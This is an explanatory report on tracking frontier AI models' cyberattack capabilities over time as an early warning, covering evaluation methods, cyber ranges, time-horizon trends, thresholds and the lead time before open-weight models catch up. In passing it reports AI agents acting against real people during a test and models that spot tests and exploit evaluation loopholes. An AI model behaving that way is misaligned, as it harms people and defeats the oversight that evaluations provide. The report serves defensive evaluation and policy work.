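# Evaluating frontier AI models over time as early warning of attacks and defences, and who does it

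## What does it mean to use model evaluations as early warning?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. Companies, governments and independent researchers test these models, including with capability evaluations, which measure what a model can do when testers try to get its best performance. Some of these evaluations cover skills that matter in crime and conflict, especially attacking and defending computer systems. When testers give successive models the same tasks, rising scores may show what attackers and defenders will be able to do some months later. Using evaluations as early warning means watching for rising scores and preparing while there is still time.

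The term "early warning" has a settled meaning in disaster management. The *early warning system* entry from the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR) includes monitoring and forecasting hazards, communication, and preparedness, so that people can act before the event. A river gauge alone does not meet this definition. Somebody also has to read the gauge and telephone the villages downstream, and the villagers need somewhere to go.

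One example is a frontier model that finds vulnerabilities in software. A vulnerability is a mistake in a program that lets an outsider make it do something its makers did not intend, and an exploit is code that takes advantage of the mistake. A developer can run the model on her own program to find vulnerabilities to repair, but an attacker can run it on the same program to find ways in. Both especially want to find zero-days, which are vulnerabilities unknown to those who could fix them. *A new frontier in artificial intelligence*, from New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), describes Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the US company Anthropic that can find zero-days and turn them into working exploits, and that has already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities.

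A model's score for finding security flaws does not measure whether attackers or defenders would benefit. *CyberDualEval* (2026) criticises existing cyber benchmarks for measuring competence without separating benign from malicious use. Its alternative is to measure how much more work someone would need to do to turn a model's answer into a harmful capability.

### Capability, uplift and outcome

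Capability is what the model can do in a test, such as finding 40 of 50 flaws planted in a body of code. Uplift is how much better a person does with the model than with their previous tools, and it varies from person to person. A professional who would have found 38 of the flaws without the model gains little, a novice who would have found none may gain a lot, and someone who can't get the model running gains nothing. The outcome is the resulting harm or protection in the world, such as systems broken into or flaws fixed before anyone exploited them.

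Capability, uplift and outcomes require different kinds of evidence. Automated tests can measure capability. Measuring uplift requires comparing people who work with the model to people who work without it. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, includes such studies among its methods. Incident records and patch counts provide evidence of outcomes after the event. A risk evaluation estimates the likely harm beforehand by considering users, targets, safeguards and defences as well as capability.

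Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, wrote down the arithmetic that lies between a test score and a harm. For each of nine kinds of cyberattack they estimated

expected yearly harm = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability that an attempt succeeds × damage per success.

An attack's probability of success depends on every step, because all of them have to work. Suppose attackers find a way in half the time and, once in, reach the valuable data unnoticed one time in ten. One attempt in twenty then succeeds. A model that always finds a way in raises this to one in ten, which doubles the expected harm if nothing else changes. With the same capability score, the model would raise expected harm by only about 11 per cent if attackers already found a way in nine times out of ten, and the probability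 of success would fall if the software's makers ran the model first and repaired what it found.

Murray and colleagues concluded that AI systems current at the time of their experiments raised the total risk in seven of the nine scenarios, with no single factor in the formula accounting for most of the increase. However, they relied on judgement to estimate those factors from benchmark scores. Nine human experts gave estimates for one scenario, and language models simulating experts did so at larger scale. The human experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. The team advised against using its exact numbers for decisions and called capability assessments "an imperfect proxy" for risk.

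Phishing, the use of fraudulent messages to extract passwords or money, shows how far evaluation results can differ from real attacks. Several studies had found that language models write effective phishing emails. But *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (Lukošiūtė and Swanda, 2025) found no matching jump in attacks after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The FBI's complaint centre detected no notable increase in 2023 over 2022. The Anti-Phishing Working Group's count rose gradually until March 2023 and then fell suddenly, which the group attributed to the closure of Freenom, a free domain-name programme. This suggests that the supply of cheap web addresses had limited phishing more than the quality of the writing had. The paper also cites Cormac Herley's argument that scammers make their emails implausible on purpose, so that only the most susceptible people reply.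 If Herley is right, the studies of fluent emails measured the wrong skill. Slow adoption of language models by scammers would also explain the figures, in which case the increase was still to come.

In June 2026 the Five Eyes intelligence alliance warned that frontier AI could transform cyber operations within months. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that by September software makers had issued patches at record rates, but nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. Defenders may have found the flaws first, or attackers may only have been slower to change their habits. Dave Chismon of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) argued that month that AI-enabled attacks would probably grow, because defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can.

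A capability test gives indirect evidence about harm and protection, but testers can run it before a model is released. Incident counts measure harm directly, but only after somebody has suffered it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments, which may entrench measures that do not work if they act too early and may leave society exposed if they wait for conclusive data. AISI cautions that its trends report "should not be read as a forecast" because its tests do not capture everything that determines a capability's effect in the world.

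### What a warning needs

UNDRR cautions that a failure in one component of a warning system can make the whole system fail. For frontier models, a working system needs repeated, comparable tests, a threshold set in advance, a way to report the results, and enough time left to act on them.

Tests have to be repeated because a single score does not show whether capabilities are changing. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports results from the institute's hardest cyber range, a simulated network on which testers can safely try a multi-step attack. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, both from the US company OpenAI, solved the range in every completed run. Their success is a sign of change because an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had not solved the same range in any attempt. AISI had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the result does not show what a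 member of the public could do with them. Testing without safeguards is the right choice for early warning, since a later model with the same skills may not have them.

A series of tests can stop giving reliable warning for several reasons. Models can become too capable for a test. Claude Mythos Preview completed an earlier AISI range in April 2026, and the institute then had to build harder ones. Testing can also stop. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after an incident, reported in August 2026, in which AI agents with internet access acted against real people during a test. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced the return of most of this work only on 1 October. Scores can also be misleading. Bengio and colleagues report that models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so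 a dangerous capability could go unnoticed before release.

*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) examines a difficulty specific to testing whether models can find flaws. If a flaw appeared in the model's training data, the model may remember it. If the flaw is newer, a model with internet access may look it up. Testers can cut off internet access, but real attackers have it, so the test becomes less like a real attack.

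The threshold is the score at which somebody has agreed to act. Gekker and colleagues want it to be convenient to measure, to correspond closely to a particular threat, and to be easy to resolve, meaning that experts who look at the results can agree whether the model has passed it. They insist on settling it while designing the test, because a dispute at that stage does far less harm than one over a finished result. In their worked example, an official worries about software developers attacking critical infrastructure from the inside. One possible threshold is a model's ability to produce malicious code that moves from machine to machine within the network and very probably escapes standard security products. A model that can only write malicious code those products would catch is below this threshold. A test that misses a dangerous capability leads to risky decisions, while one that is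 too strict restricts useful models and may erode the trust that evaluations need when a real danger comes.

An early-warning threshold must also be below the level of capability that would be dangerous. According to a passage reproduced in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, uses "alert thresholds" of this sort. The company sets them to flag a model that might reach a critical capability before the next risk assessment, and may test more often or move the threshold if models improve too fast for its safety buffer. The buffer must therefore cover at least the progress models make between assessments.

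Developers have often left their warning thresholds undefined. In July 2025, *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) observed that Anthropic had not yet specified which capabilities would place a model at level 4 of its safety scale, although it expected to reach that level within two years. xAI had named its benchmarks but not the scores that would trigger a response. A year later, according to *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026), published thresholds still differed substantially between developers, and nobody could reliably confirm that a model had crossed one. These differences can block joint action even when everyone has the same test results.

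A result also has to reach people who can use it. O'Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024), in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, proposed a clearinghouse through which AI developers, US agencies and other private organisations would share early information about capabilities useful for both attack and defence. No law guaranteed that they would share it. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* points out that even while an earlier US executive order on AI was in force, companies never had to run particular evaluations or report particular capabilities. A newer order, EO 14409, creates a classified government assessment of models' cyber capabilities, as FAS's *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* describes. A classified finding can reach the right officials without reaching the person who runs a hospital's network. Britain issued a public warning in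 December 2026, the month of the Zero Energy result. The NCSC, which had advised AISI on its ranges, addressed all organisations in its post *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*.

A warning's usefulness also depends on its lead time, which is the time between the warning and the capability's wide use. Open-weight models set one limit on lead time, because their developers publish the parameters, so anyone can run or alter the models and nobody can recall them. AISI found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the cyber performance of closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap was 6 to 10 months. For the flaw-finding model, software makers therefore have roughly 4 to 7 months to search their own products and write repairs, and their customers have to install the repairs too. Even a perfectly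 accurate warning is of little use to an organisation that takes a year to update its machines.

### Where the idea came from

In August 2021, Jess Whittlestone, then at the University of Cambridge, and Jack Clark of Anthropic proposed that governments measure and monitor AI development. In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (Whittlestone and Clark, 2021), they argued that governments kept being surprised by technologies such as facial recognition and deepfakes, which had been in development for well over a decade, and that calling in experts each time was too slow. They defined measurement as gathering information that reduces uncertainty about something, such as how well a system carries out a task, and monitoring as continuing to measure over time to notice change. Under their proposal, governments would contract out some of the work but set the objectives and keep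 the core data themselves.

Monitoring would also let governments compare one trend with another. Whittlestone and Clark suggested that if offensive applications of AI were developing much faster than defensive ones, governments might act to improve the balance. A spike in research on AI for cyberattack might likewise lead them to spend more on cyberdefence. Governments could respond in either case without predicting a particular attack. Whittlestone and Clark proposed using mostly public sources, such as research papers, benchmark results and estimates of computing power, and expected governments to analyse commercial systems with no more access than an ordinary customer has. AISI's tests of models with safeguards disabled require much more access than that.

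They foresaw how the scheme might go wrong. A government could pay for a "measurement body" that had no connection to the right departments and produced nothing that fed into a decision, and to avoid this they recommended small pilot projects, each tied to a clear policy need. They also predicted what would follow if governments did not take up the proposal:

- Companies would exploit the lack of measurement to deploy AI that harmed third parties, and governments would lack the tools to respond.
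- Governments would fall further behind companies in what they knew, and unwelcome surprises would lead to hurried and ill-informed laws.
- Others would fill the gap, most likely with private money, and their measurements would serve commercial interests more than civic ones.

These predictions are awkward to score. They depend on governments doing nothing, and the UK has tested frontier models since November 2023.

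Whittlestone and Clark also co-wrote *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023), which applied early warning to dangerous capabilities. The paper is concerned with harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars. It proposes that developers test whether a model has the capabilities to cause such harm, with cyber-offence first on the list, and whether it is inclined to use them. Before a large training run, a developer would look for warning signs in weaker models, both earlier and experimental ones, and try to forecast the planned model's results. It would then test again at intervals during the run. A sufficiently worrying result should delay or pause the training. The tests need tasks of widely varying difficulty, because weaker models would all score zero on a test made only of hard tasks, which would give no warning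 before a model passed.

Toby Shevlane presented the paper to the public under the title *An early warning system for novel AI risks* (2023). Google DeepMind (2024) still wrote of a future early warning system, and described research on estimating how close a model is to succeeding at a task it fails.

Shevlane and colleagues acknowledged that evaluations can miss capabilities. Some capabilities emerge only at greater scale, so weaker models show no sign of them. Others go unnoticed in models already in use. GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason step by step significantly improved its performance. Unlike the 2021 proposal, the paper directs the warning chiefly to the developer, who must decide whether to train or release a model, though policymakers and others were also to receive reports. The capabilities it lists are mostly offensive, and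 it has no matching list of what defenders might gain.

Even so, the paper recommended that policymakers "systematically track" dangerous capabilities and suggested a formal reporting process. The common complaint since then is that no institution does this systematically. AISI studied more than 30 frontier systems in its first two years, but that number alone doesn't refute the complaint. Early warning in the full sense means testing successive models in comparable ways, for what they offer defenders as well as attackers, against thresholds fixed beforehand, and getting the results to people who still have time to act. The claim at issue is that no institution does all of this systematically.

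## How is a model's ability to carry out a cyberattack measured?

Testers measure a model's ability to attack computer systems by giving it tasks and counting how many it completes. The tasks range from exam questions about computer security to breaking into a real phone. More realistic tasks give better evidence about real attacks, but they are harder to score and to repeat in the same form a year later. Early warning requires both realism and repetition, so testers use several kinds of test.

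### Questions, puzzles and known flaws

The cheapest test is to ask a model multiple-choice questions about attack methods and score it by the share it gets right. Some tests use open questions, which a second language model marks. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, a Google DeepMind study by Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), points out that it is difficult to write questions that reflect real offensive work but that a model cannot answer from memory. A model may also describe a tool correctly and still fail to use it.

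Capture-the-flag puzzles test whether a model can carry out hacking tasks. They come from competitions in which security specialists break into deliberately vulnerable programs to retrieve a secret string, called the flag. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) collects 40 puzzles from four competitions. The model receives a description and some files, and often a server to attack. It writes a command, a program runs the command on a Linux computer, and the model reads the output before writing the next one. It scores 1 if it finds the flag and 0 if it does not, so nobody has to judge the quality of its work.

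A pass-or-fail score does not show that a model is getting close to solving a puzzle, so Zhang and colleagues split each puzzle into subtasks with their own answers, such as naming the file that contains the login details. They also recorded the fastest human team's time on each puzzle, which ranged from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. Without subtasks to guide them, the eight models tested solved no puzzle that had taken the fastest team more than 11 minutes.

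AISI has a private suite of such puzzles. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) used 71 of them, covering skills such as web exploitation and reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its original code). AISI grades difficulty by human experience. An apprentice task suits someone with less than a year in the field, and an expert task typically needs ten years or more. Models are less likely to have seen the answers to private puzzles in training than the answers to public ones, but outsiders cannot check the scores. Irregular, a company that builds cyber evaluations, charts scores over time on the public Cybench puzzles in *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks*. The chart relies largely on developers' own reports, which cover subsets of the puzzles. Some older scores in it are lower than first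 published, to correct for contaminated training data.

Most puzzles test one skill on one small system. The model does not have to cross a network, and nobody is trying to stop it.

Tests such as CyberGym use flaws from real software instead. The model must produce an input that triggers a known flaw, and its score is the share of flaws it triggers. The programs are larger and messier than those in a puzzle. Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTCYBERRANGE*, object that these tests leave out much of an attack, such as moving from one machine to the next. The flaws are also public, so a model may remember them. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* adds that triggering a flaw does not show whether the model could have discovered it first.

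### Cyber ranges

Cyber ranges test whether a model can carry out an intrusion from start to finish. In the talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Ghanem (2025) explained that the institute first adapted public puzzles, but found that they were too simple and unrealistic and included little of the monitoring that defenders do. Its designers now build their own networks, choosing the operating systems, the layout and any defensive tools.

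AISI's best-known range, The Last Ones, simulates a corporate network. The model starts with access to the network and has to copy sensitive data out of a protected internal database. The attack has 32 steps, grouped into nine milestones that include exploring the network, obtaining login details and moving between machines. The model works alone with standard security tools. When its record of the attempt grows too long for it to process at once, the software replaces the earlier parts with a summary. AISI reports the average number of steps completed and how many attempts completed all 32. Another range, Cooling Tower, has seven steps and simulates an attack on an industrial control system, which runs physical machinery.

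AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. The testers gave each model a budget of tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. With 10 million tokens, GPT-4o, the oldest model, completed 1.7 of the 32 steps on average, and Claude Opus 4.6, the newest, completed 9.8. Raising the budget to 100 million tokens increased the number of steps completed by up to 59 per cent and required no particular skill from the operator. Progress rose roughly with the logarithm of the budget, and AISI found no plateau. Doubling the budget from 10 to 20 million tokens therefore added about as many steps as doubling it from 50 to 100 million.

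Some steps are harder than others. In the best run of that study, a model completed 22 of the 32 steps, but AISI estimated that those would take a human expert only about 6 of the 14 hours needed for the whole range. The estimate of human time is rough, since AISI's later publications give 20 hours for the same range.

On Cooling Tower, the industrial range, the most recent models in the study averaged 1.2 to 1.4 of the seven steps, and none completed more than three. A low score there does not necessarily mean a model is weak with industrial equipment. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview at first failed the range because it got stuck in the ordinary computer network, so the result revealed little about its skill with industrial equipment. A newer version of the model later completed the range.

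These two ranges had no active defenders or defensive tools, and there was no penalty for actions that would set off alarms. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had been given access.

AgentCyberRange, built by Liu and colleagues at Fudan University, is a benchmark that anyone can download, and it adds some of the missing defences. Its eight simulated networks contain 156 machines, 113 of them decoys off the attack path. Some networks run antivirus software, and in some an AI agent defends by reacting to suspicious activity. To score a run, a program checks each machine for a marker file that the attacking model can place there only after gaining control of the machine. Another part of the benchmark has 110 flaws, 18 of them zero-days, in 15 real web applications. There the program checks that the model has exploited the intended flaw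 and produced a real effect.

Liu and colleagues gave each model up to 500 steps on a network and 150 on a web application. The best performer, GPT-5.5, succeeded at 31.7 per cent of the network tasks and 16.1 per cent of the web tasks, averaged over three attempts. Counting a task as solved if any of the three attempts succeeded raises the figures to 43.9 and 28.2 per cent. These higher figures are more relevant to targets where an attacker can keep trying unnoticed, since an alert defender may allow only one attempt. The models also often set off honeypots, which are fake services meant to reveal intruders. This could give away a real attack, but it doesn't affect the score, which counts only markers.

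GPT-5.5 also did much better when the testers told it about specific weaknesses in the networks, where its success rate rose to 46.3 per cent. Comparing results with and without such hints helps to show whether a model fails because it cannot find a weakness or because it cannot exploit one.

### Real products

FrontierCyber, Irregular's newest benchmark, tests models against real products, such as physical phones and current database software, with their normal defences in place. Irregular doesn't plant flaws or tell the model where to look. For each challenge, it sets the system, the goal and the starting position, including the tools and budget. For example, the model might start with the access of an ordinary phone app and have to read a file that the app has no permission to open. The model succeeds if it retrieves a hidden value that only a successful attack would reveal.

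Irregular also gives credit for partial progress. Its staff install an app with a distinctive name on some phones. A web browser has no legitimate way to learn which other apps are on the phone. If a model with access only through the browser mentions the app's name in its reasoning, it has probably found a new flaw, even if it never reaches the goal.

The drawback is that nobody knows in advance how hard a challenge is, or whether it has a feasible solution, so a failure could mean that the model is weak or that the product is secure. Irregular predicts each challenge's difficulty from features such as the complexity of the code and how much scrutiny it has had, then corrects the prediction after seeing what models achieve. It judges a model on the whole set of challenges rather than on any single one.

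Real products change as vendors patch flaws, and researchers publish new flaws that a later model could look up. Irregular therefore treats results as comparable only if the models ran on the same version of the benchmark at the same time. For example, it advises against comparing a model tested in June with another tested in September. To measure progress, testers have to rerun the old model alongside the new one, which is possible only while the old one is still available. The benchmark also doesn't measure stealth, though Irregular describes penalties for triggering alerts as a possible extension.

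### The time horizon

Scores of 60 per cent on one test and 30 per cent on another cannot show whether models are improving, because the tests may differ in difficulty. The research non-profit METR developed a measure called the time horizon, first for software tasks. It places tasks of different difficulty on a single scale, the time a human expert needs to complete them. Testers calculate a model's time horizon as follows.

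1. They time human experts on each task.
2. They run the model several times on each task and record how often it succeeds.
3. They fit an S-shaped curve, called a logistic curve, that relates the probability of success to the logarithm of the human time. The logarithm makes the difference between one minute and two count as much as the difference between four hours and eight.
4. They read off the task length at which the curve passes through 50 per cent, or through 80 per cent if they want a measure of reliable performance.

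Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose the fitted curve is

p = 1/(1 + exp(−0.7 · log2(T50/t)))

where p is the probability of success, t is the time a human expert needs, and T50 is the 50 per cent horizon, here 120 minutes. The number 0.7 sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

| Human time for the task | log2(T50/t) | Probability that the model succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 3 | 89% |
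| 30 minutes | 2 | 80% |
| 60 minutes | 1 | 67% |
| 120 minutes | 0 | 50% |
| 240 minutes | −1 | 33% |
| 480 minutes | −2 | 20% |

The 80 per cent horizon is the value of t at which p is 0.8. There, exp(−0.7 · log2(T50/t)) must equal 0.25, so log2(T50/t) is 1.98 and t is about 30 minutes. The same model therefore has a horizon of two hours at 50 per cent reliability and about half an hour at 80 per cent. A steeper curve narrows the gap. With 1.4 in place of 0.7, the 80 per cent horizon would be about an hour.

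The doubling time is how long the horizon takes to double as new models are released. If the best model a year earlier had an 80 per cent horizon of 7.5 minutes, the horizon has doubled twice in 12 months, to 30 minutes, so the doubling time is six months. One bad measurement can change this figure a lot. If the newer model's horizon were really 60 minutes, it would have doubled three times, and the doubling time would be four months. With more than two models, testers plot the logarithm of each horizon against the model's release date and fit a straight line.

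AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* applies this method to the institute's puzzles. To test how much the trend depended on any one model, AISI left out each in turn, and its estimate of 4.7 months ranged only from 4.1 to 5.0. The human times are less reliable, because AISI timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the others. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12, so the method cannot measure the strongest models' ability precisely.

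A time horizon also applies only to tasks like those in the test. AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80 per cent of the time at cyber tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, if they are similar to those in AISI's test suite. Models fail at some tasks that people finish quickly, and they easily complete some that people find hard.

Another difficulty is deciding whose completion time to use. Peters (2025), in *Extending Cyber Task Horizons*, describes an early attempt across five benchmarks, which gave the best models of June 2025 a 50 per cent horizon of 6 minutes. Many of the human times came from Cybench, which uses the time of the fastest team in a competition. In the discussion of *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity*, Peters agreed that this could help explain the low figure, because a task looks short when an exceptional team sets the time. *Evaluating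 AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (2025) shows the same effect in a hacking contest, where the horizon changed with the percentage of top human teams counted as experts.

Horizons from different testers are hard to compare. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus Research, working with ten security professionals, found a horizon of about three hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex. That is a 50 per cent horizon on Lyptus's own tasks, so it does not contradict a much shorter 80 per cent horizon from AISI.

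### Keeping the conditions the same

A rising score is evidence of a more capable model only if the testing conditions stay the same. One condition is the agent software, which passes the model's commands to a computer and returns the results. Zhang and colleagues tried four versions of it on Cybench. Giving models a fuller terminal or web search improved Claude 3.5 Sonnet's results but worsened GPT-4o's, so changing the software can change which model looks better. AISI calculates its horizons with a simple agent, which keeps the comparison fair but understates what a determined attacker could get from a model. In the contest that produced the crowdsourced results, one team spent about 500 hours building its agent and another 17.

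Liu and colleagues instead ran models with their developers' own agent software where it existed. This is closer to how people use the models, but it means that GPT-5.5's lead on their benchmark is a lead for the model and its software combined.

Safeguards also need to be the same for every model. AISI disables them as a standard part of its cyber tests, according to a statement quoted by CyberScoop. If safeguards stayed on, a developer could lower its model's score by tightening them, without changing what the model can do. Liu and colleagues had a similar problem when Claude Opus 4.7 refused to continue in 12 trials on the simulated networks. They left those trials out of its success rate. This avoids counting a refusal as a lack of skill, but it could distort the result if the model refused more often on some networks than on others.

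### What a token cap gains and hides

AISI allows models 2.5 million tokens per task when it measures time horizons, compared with 100 million on its cyber ranges. The cap lets the institute compare new models with old ones on equal terms. Without it, the newest models succeed so often that their estimated success rate stays above 80 per cent even on the longest tasks, and the time horizon cannot be calculated.

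Limiting the number of tokens a model can use leads to a large underestimate of its ability. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lifts the 80 per cent horizon of the most capable models from roughly 2 hours to 14. The 14-hour figure is uncertain because the longest task in AISI's earlier description of the suite takes 12 hours, but the horizon clearly rises. The tokens a model needs grow roughly in line with the time a person needs, from thousands for a one-minute task to millions for a one-hour task, so a limit affects the longest tasks first. No model that AISI tested completed The Last Ones with a limit below 30 million tokens.

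The cap also understates the trend, because newer models make better use of extra tokens and so are held back more than older ones. For models released over the past year, AISI found that the trend was about 60 per cent steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. That difference would shorten a doubling time of five months to about three. An early-warning system that used only the low cap would therefore lead defenders to expect more time than they had.

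The hidden capabilities are also inexpensive to use. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study with Irregular, found that models solved about 8 per cent of AISI's tasks only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. At the higher limit, an attempt cost about $10 on average and never more than $60, which many criminals could afford. At that average price, testers would pay about $3,550 per model for five attempts at each of 71 puzzles. Tests on long ranges and repeated tests of many models cost more.

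Irregular suggests reporting the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. If ten attempts cost $10 each and two succeed, each success costs $50. As the budget grows, this figure usually falls because more attempts succeed, then rises once the extra tokens go to attempts that have already gone wrong. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting results across a wide range of budgets and comparing models at the same budget. Covering a wide range helps to show what both poorly funded and well-funded attackers could do.

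### Which stage of an attack gets cheaper?

Even a full set of scores does not show defenders where to spend their money. For example, Rodriguez and colleagues point out that a company cannot tell from a high score on a reverse-engineering puzzle whether to buy different software or change its emergency plans. They propose asking instead at which stage of an attack AI would lower the attacker's cost the most.

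They started with the cyberattack chain, a standard model that divides an attack into seven stages, from researching the target to achieving the attacker's goal. To choose realistic cases, they analysed more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, catalogued by Google's threat intelligence staff, and picked seven common types of attack, including phishing and malware. They then used incident records and interviews with experts to find the bottlenecks, the stages that take attackers the most time, effort or skill. Finally, they chose tests that matched those bottlenecks.

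In an invented example, an attack costs $100,000, including $60,000 to find a way in and $5,000 to write messages to victims. A model that halves the cost of finding a way in saves the attacker $30,000, while one that halves the cost of the messages saves $2,500, however well it writes. Defenders would do best to concentrate on AI that helps attackers find a way in. Murray and colleagues likewise want defenders to use their risk models to find where AI helps attackers most.

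The team tested an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 unpublished challenges. It solved 11: both of the trivial ones, 4 of 8 easy ones, 4 of 28 medium ones and 1 of 12 hard ones. It did best at avoiding detection and identification, with a 40 per cent success rate, and worst at exploiting vulnerabilities, with about 6 per cent. The team concluded that the model could not give attackers breakthrough capabilities, and that existing tests did not sufficiently cover evasion or keeping access to a system after a break-in.

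This result is from 2025, and later models have far surpassed the one tested. That model could run only 30 commands per challenge, which may have lowered its score. The choice of stages to test is the more lasting contribution. Rodriguez and colleagues proposed a score for how much a model reduces attackers' costs, but instead published success rates and a chart of potential savings by stage, so the savings are inferred from the model's performance alone.

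Uplift studies can directly measure part of the help a model gives attackers. AISI commissioned one from the research organisation RAND, published as *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (2026), which focused on people below expert level. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes how quickly such findings can go out of date. Participants found the harder puzzles very difficult even with eight hours and the best chatbots of August 2025, but people with no security expertise can now solve all of them by handing the work to an AI agent.

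## How fast are attack capabilities growing, and how soon do they spread?

Recent estimates suggest that the length of the hacking tasks that the best models can complete doubles every five to eight months. Open-weight models reach the same skill level about four to seven months after the leading closed models. Both figures are rough, partly because the tests keep becoming too easy for new models.

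### Puzzles and time horizons

Cybench, the public set of puzzles, has one of the longer records. According to Irregular, the best models solved about 10 per cent of it in early 2024 and 82 per cent in November 2025. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. According to *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by the research organisation Epoch AI, the model essentially saturates both Cybench and CyberGym, a test of whether models can trigger known flaws, which leaves little room to measure further progress on either.

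Progress on AISI's private puzzles has been similar. No model could complete the expert-level tasks before April 2025. A year later, AISI found that Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73 per cent of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 71.4 per cent soon afterwards, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, which gives Mythos Preview 68.6 per cent instead of 73. The two models were about equally good at these puzzles, since Mythos Preview's two scores differ from each other by more than either differs from GPT-5.5's.

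A percentage cannot rise past 100, so AISI tracks the pace of progress with time horizons. In November 2025 it estimated that the horizon doubled every 8 months. In February 2026 it estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months, counting from the arrival in late 2024 of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

If the horizon doubles every d months, it grows by a factor of 2^(12/d) in a year. A doubling time of 8 months gives 2^1.5, or about 2.8-fold growth, and 4.7 months gives 2^2.55, or about 5.9-fold. If a model manages one-hour tasks today, its successor two years later would manage 8-hour tasks at the slower rate and 34-hour tasks at the faster one.

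Other groups' estimates mostly fall in the same range.

| Series | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| METR, software tasks, early estimate | 7 months | 3.3-fold |
| Peters, cyber tasks, mid-2025 | 5 months | 5.3-fold |
| AISI, cyber tasks, November 2025 | 8 months | 2.8-fold |
| AISI, cyber tasks, February 2026 | 4.7 months | 5.9-fold |
| Lyptus Research, cyber tasks since 2019 | 9.8 months | 2.3-fold |
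| Lyptus Research, cyber tasks since 2024 | 5.7 months | 4.3-fold |
| METR, software tasks since late 2024 | 4.2 months | 7.2-fold |

Estimates of the growth rate depend heavily on their starting date. The Decoder reports two figures from the same Lyptus Research study, and the one that starts in 2024 shows much faster growth. Progress has therefore sped up, and estimates that cover different periods are not strictly comparable. Peters's five-month figure comes from a rough research note, but it was closer to AISI's later estimate than AISI's first estimate was.

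The last row is AISI's calculation from METR's results. METR tests software engineering, a broader skill than hacking, but the two rates are close. Models may be getting better at hacking mainly because they are getting better at long technical work in general. If so, a developer's models would get better at hacking with each release even if the developer never trained them to attack anything.

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both of AISI's trends, but AISI could not say by how much. Mythos Preview completed all six of the suite's longest tasks on every attempt, even with the limit of 2.5 million tokens, and GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them. AISI therefore had hardly any failures to use in fitting a time horizon. It left open whether the results were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

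Epoch AI got round this problem by combining about fifteen cyber benchmarks, some of them new and much harder, into a single index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025. In April 2026 it reached the level that the trend implied for November. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. The uncertainty is wide, with 90 per cent intervals of 3 to 13 months for Mythos Preview and 1 to 5 months for GPT-5.5.

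Some sceptics had argued that Mythos Preview was no better than GPT-5.5. Epoch AI attributes part of the disagreement to how the models were compared. Some early comparisons used an unfinished version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5. Others used benchmarks on which both models scored close to the maximum, so a large difference in ability would hardly show.

The index mostly measures how well models write exploits for known flaws. It is less clear whether Mythos Preview was also a leap in finding flaws. At 21 notable organisations, the number of newly recorded serious flaws exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142 per cent in April and 262 per cent in May. But organisations may have found more because they were searching harder, as Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave selected organisations the model, with up to $100 million in credits, to secure their software. In curl, a heavily audited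 code library that AI tools had already scanned, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

### From single tasks to whole attacks

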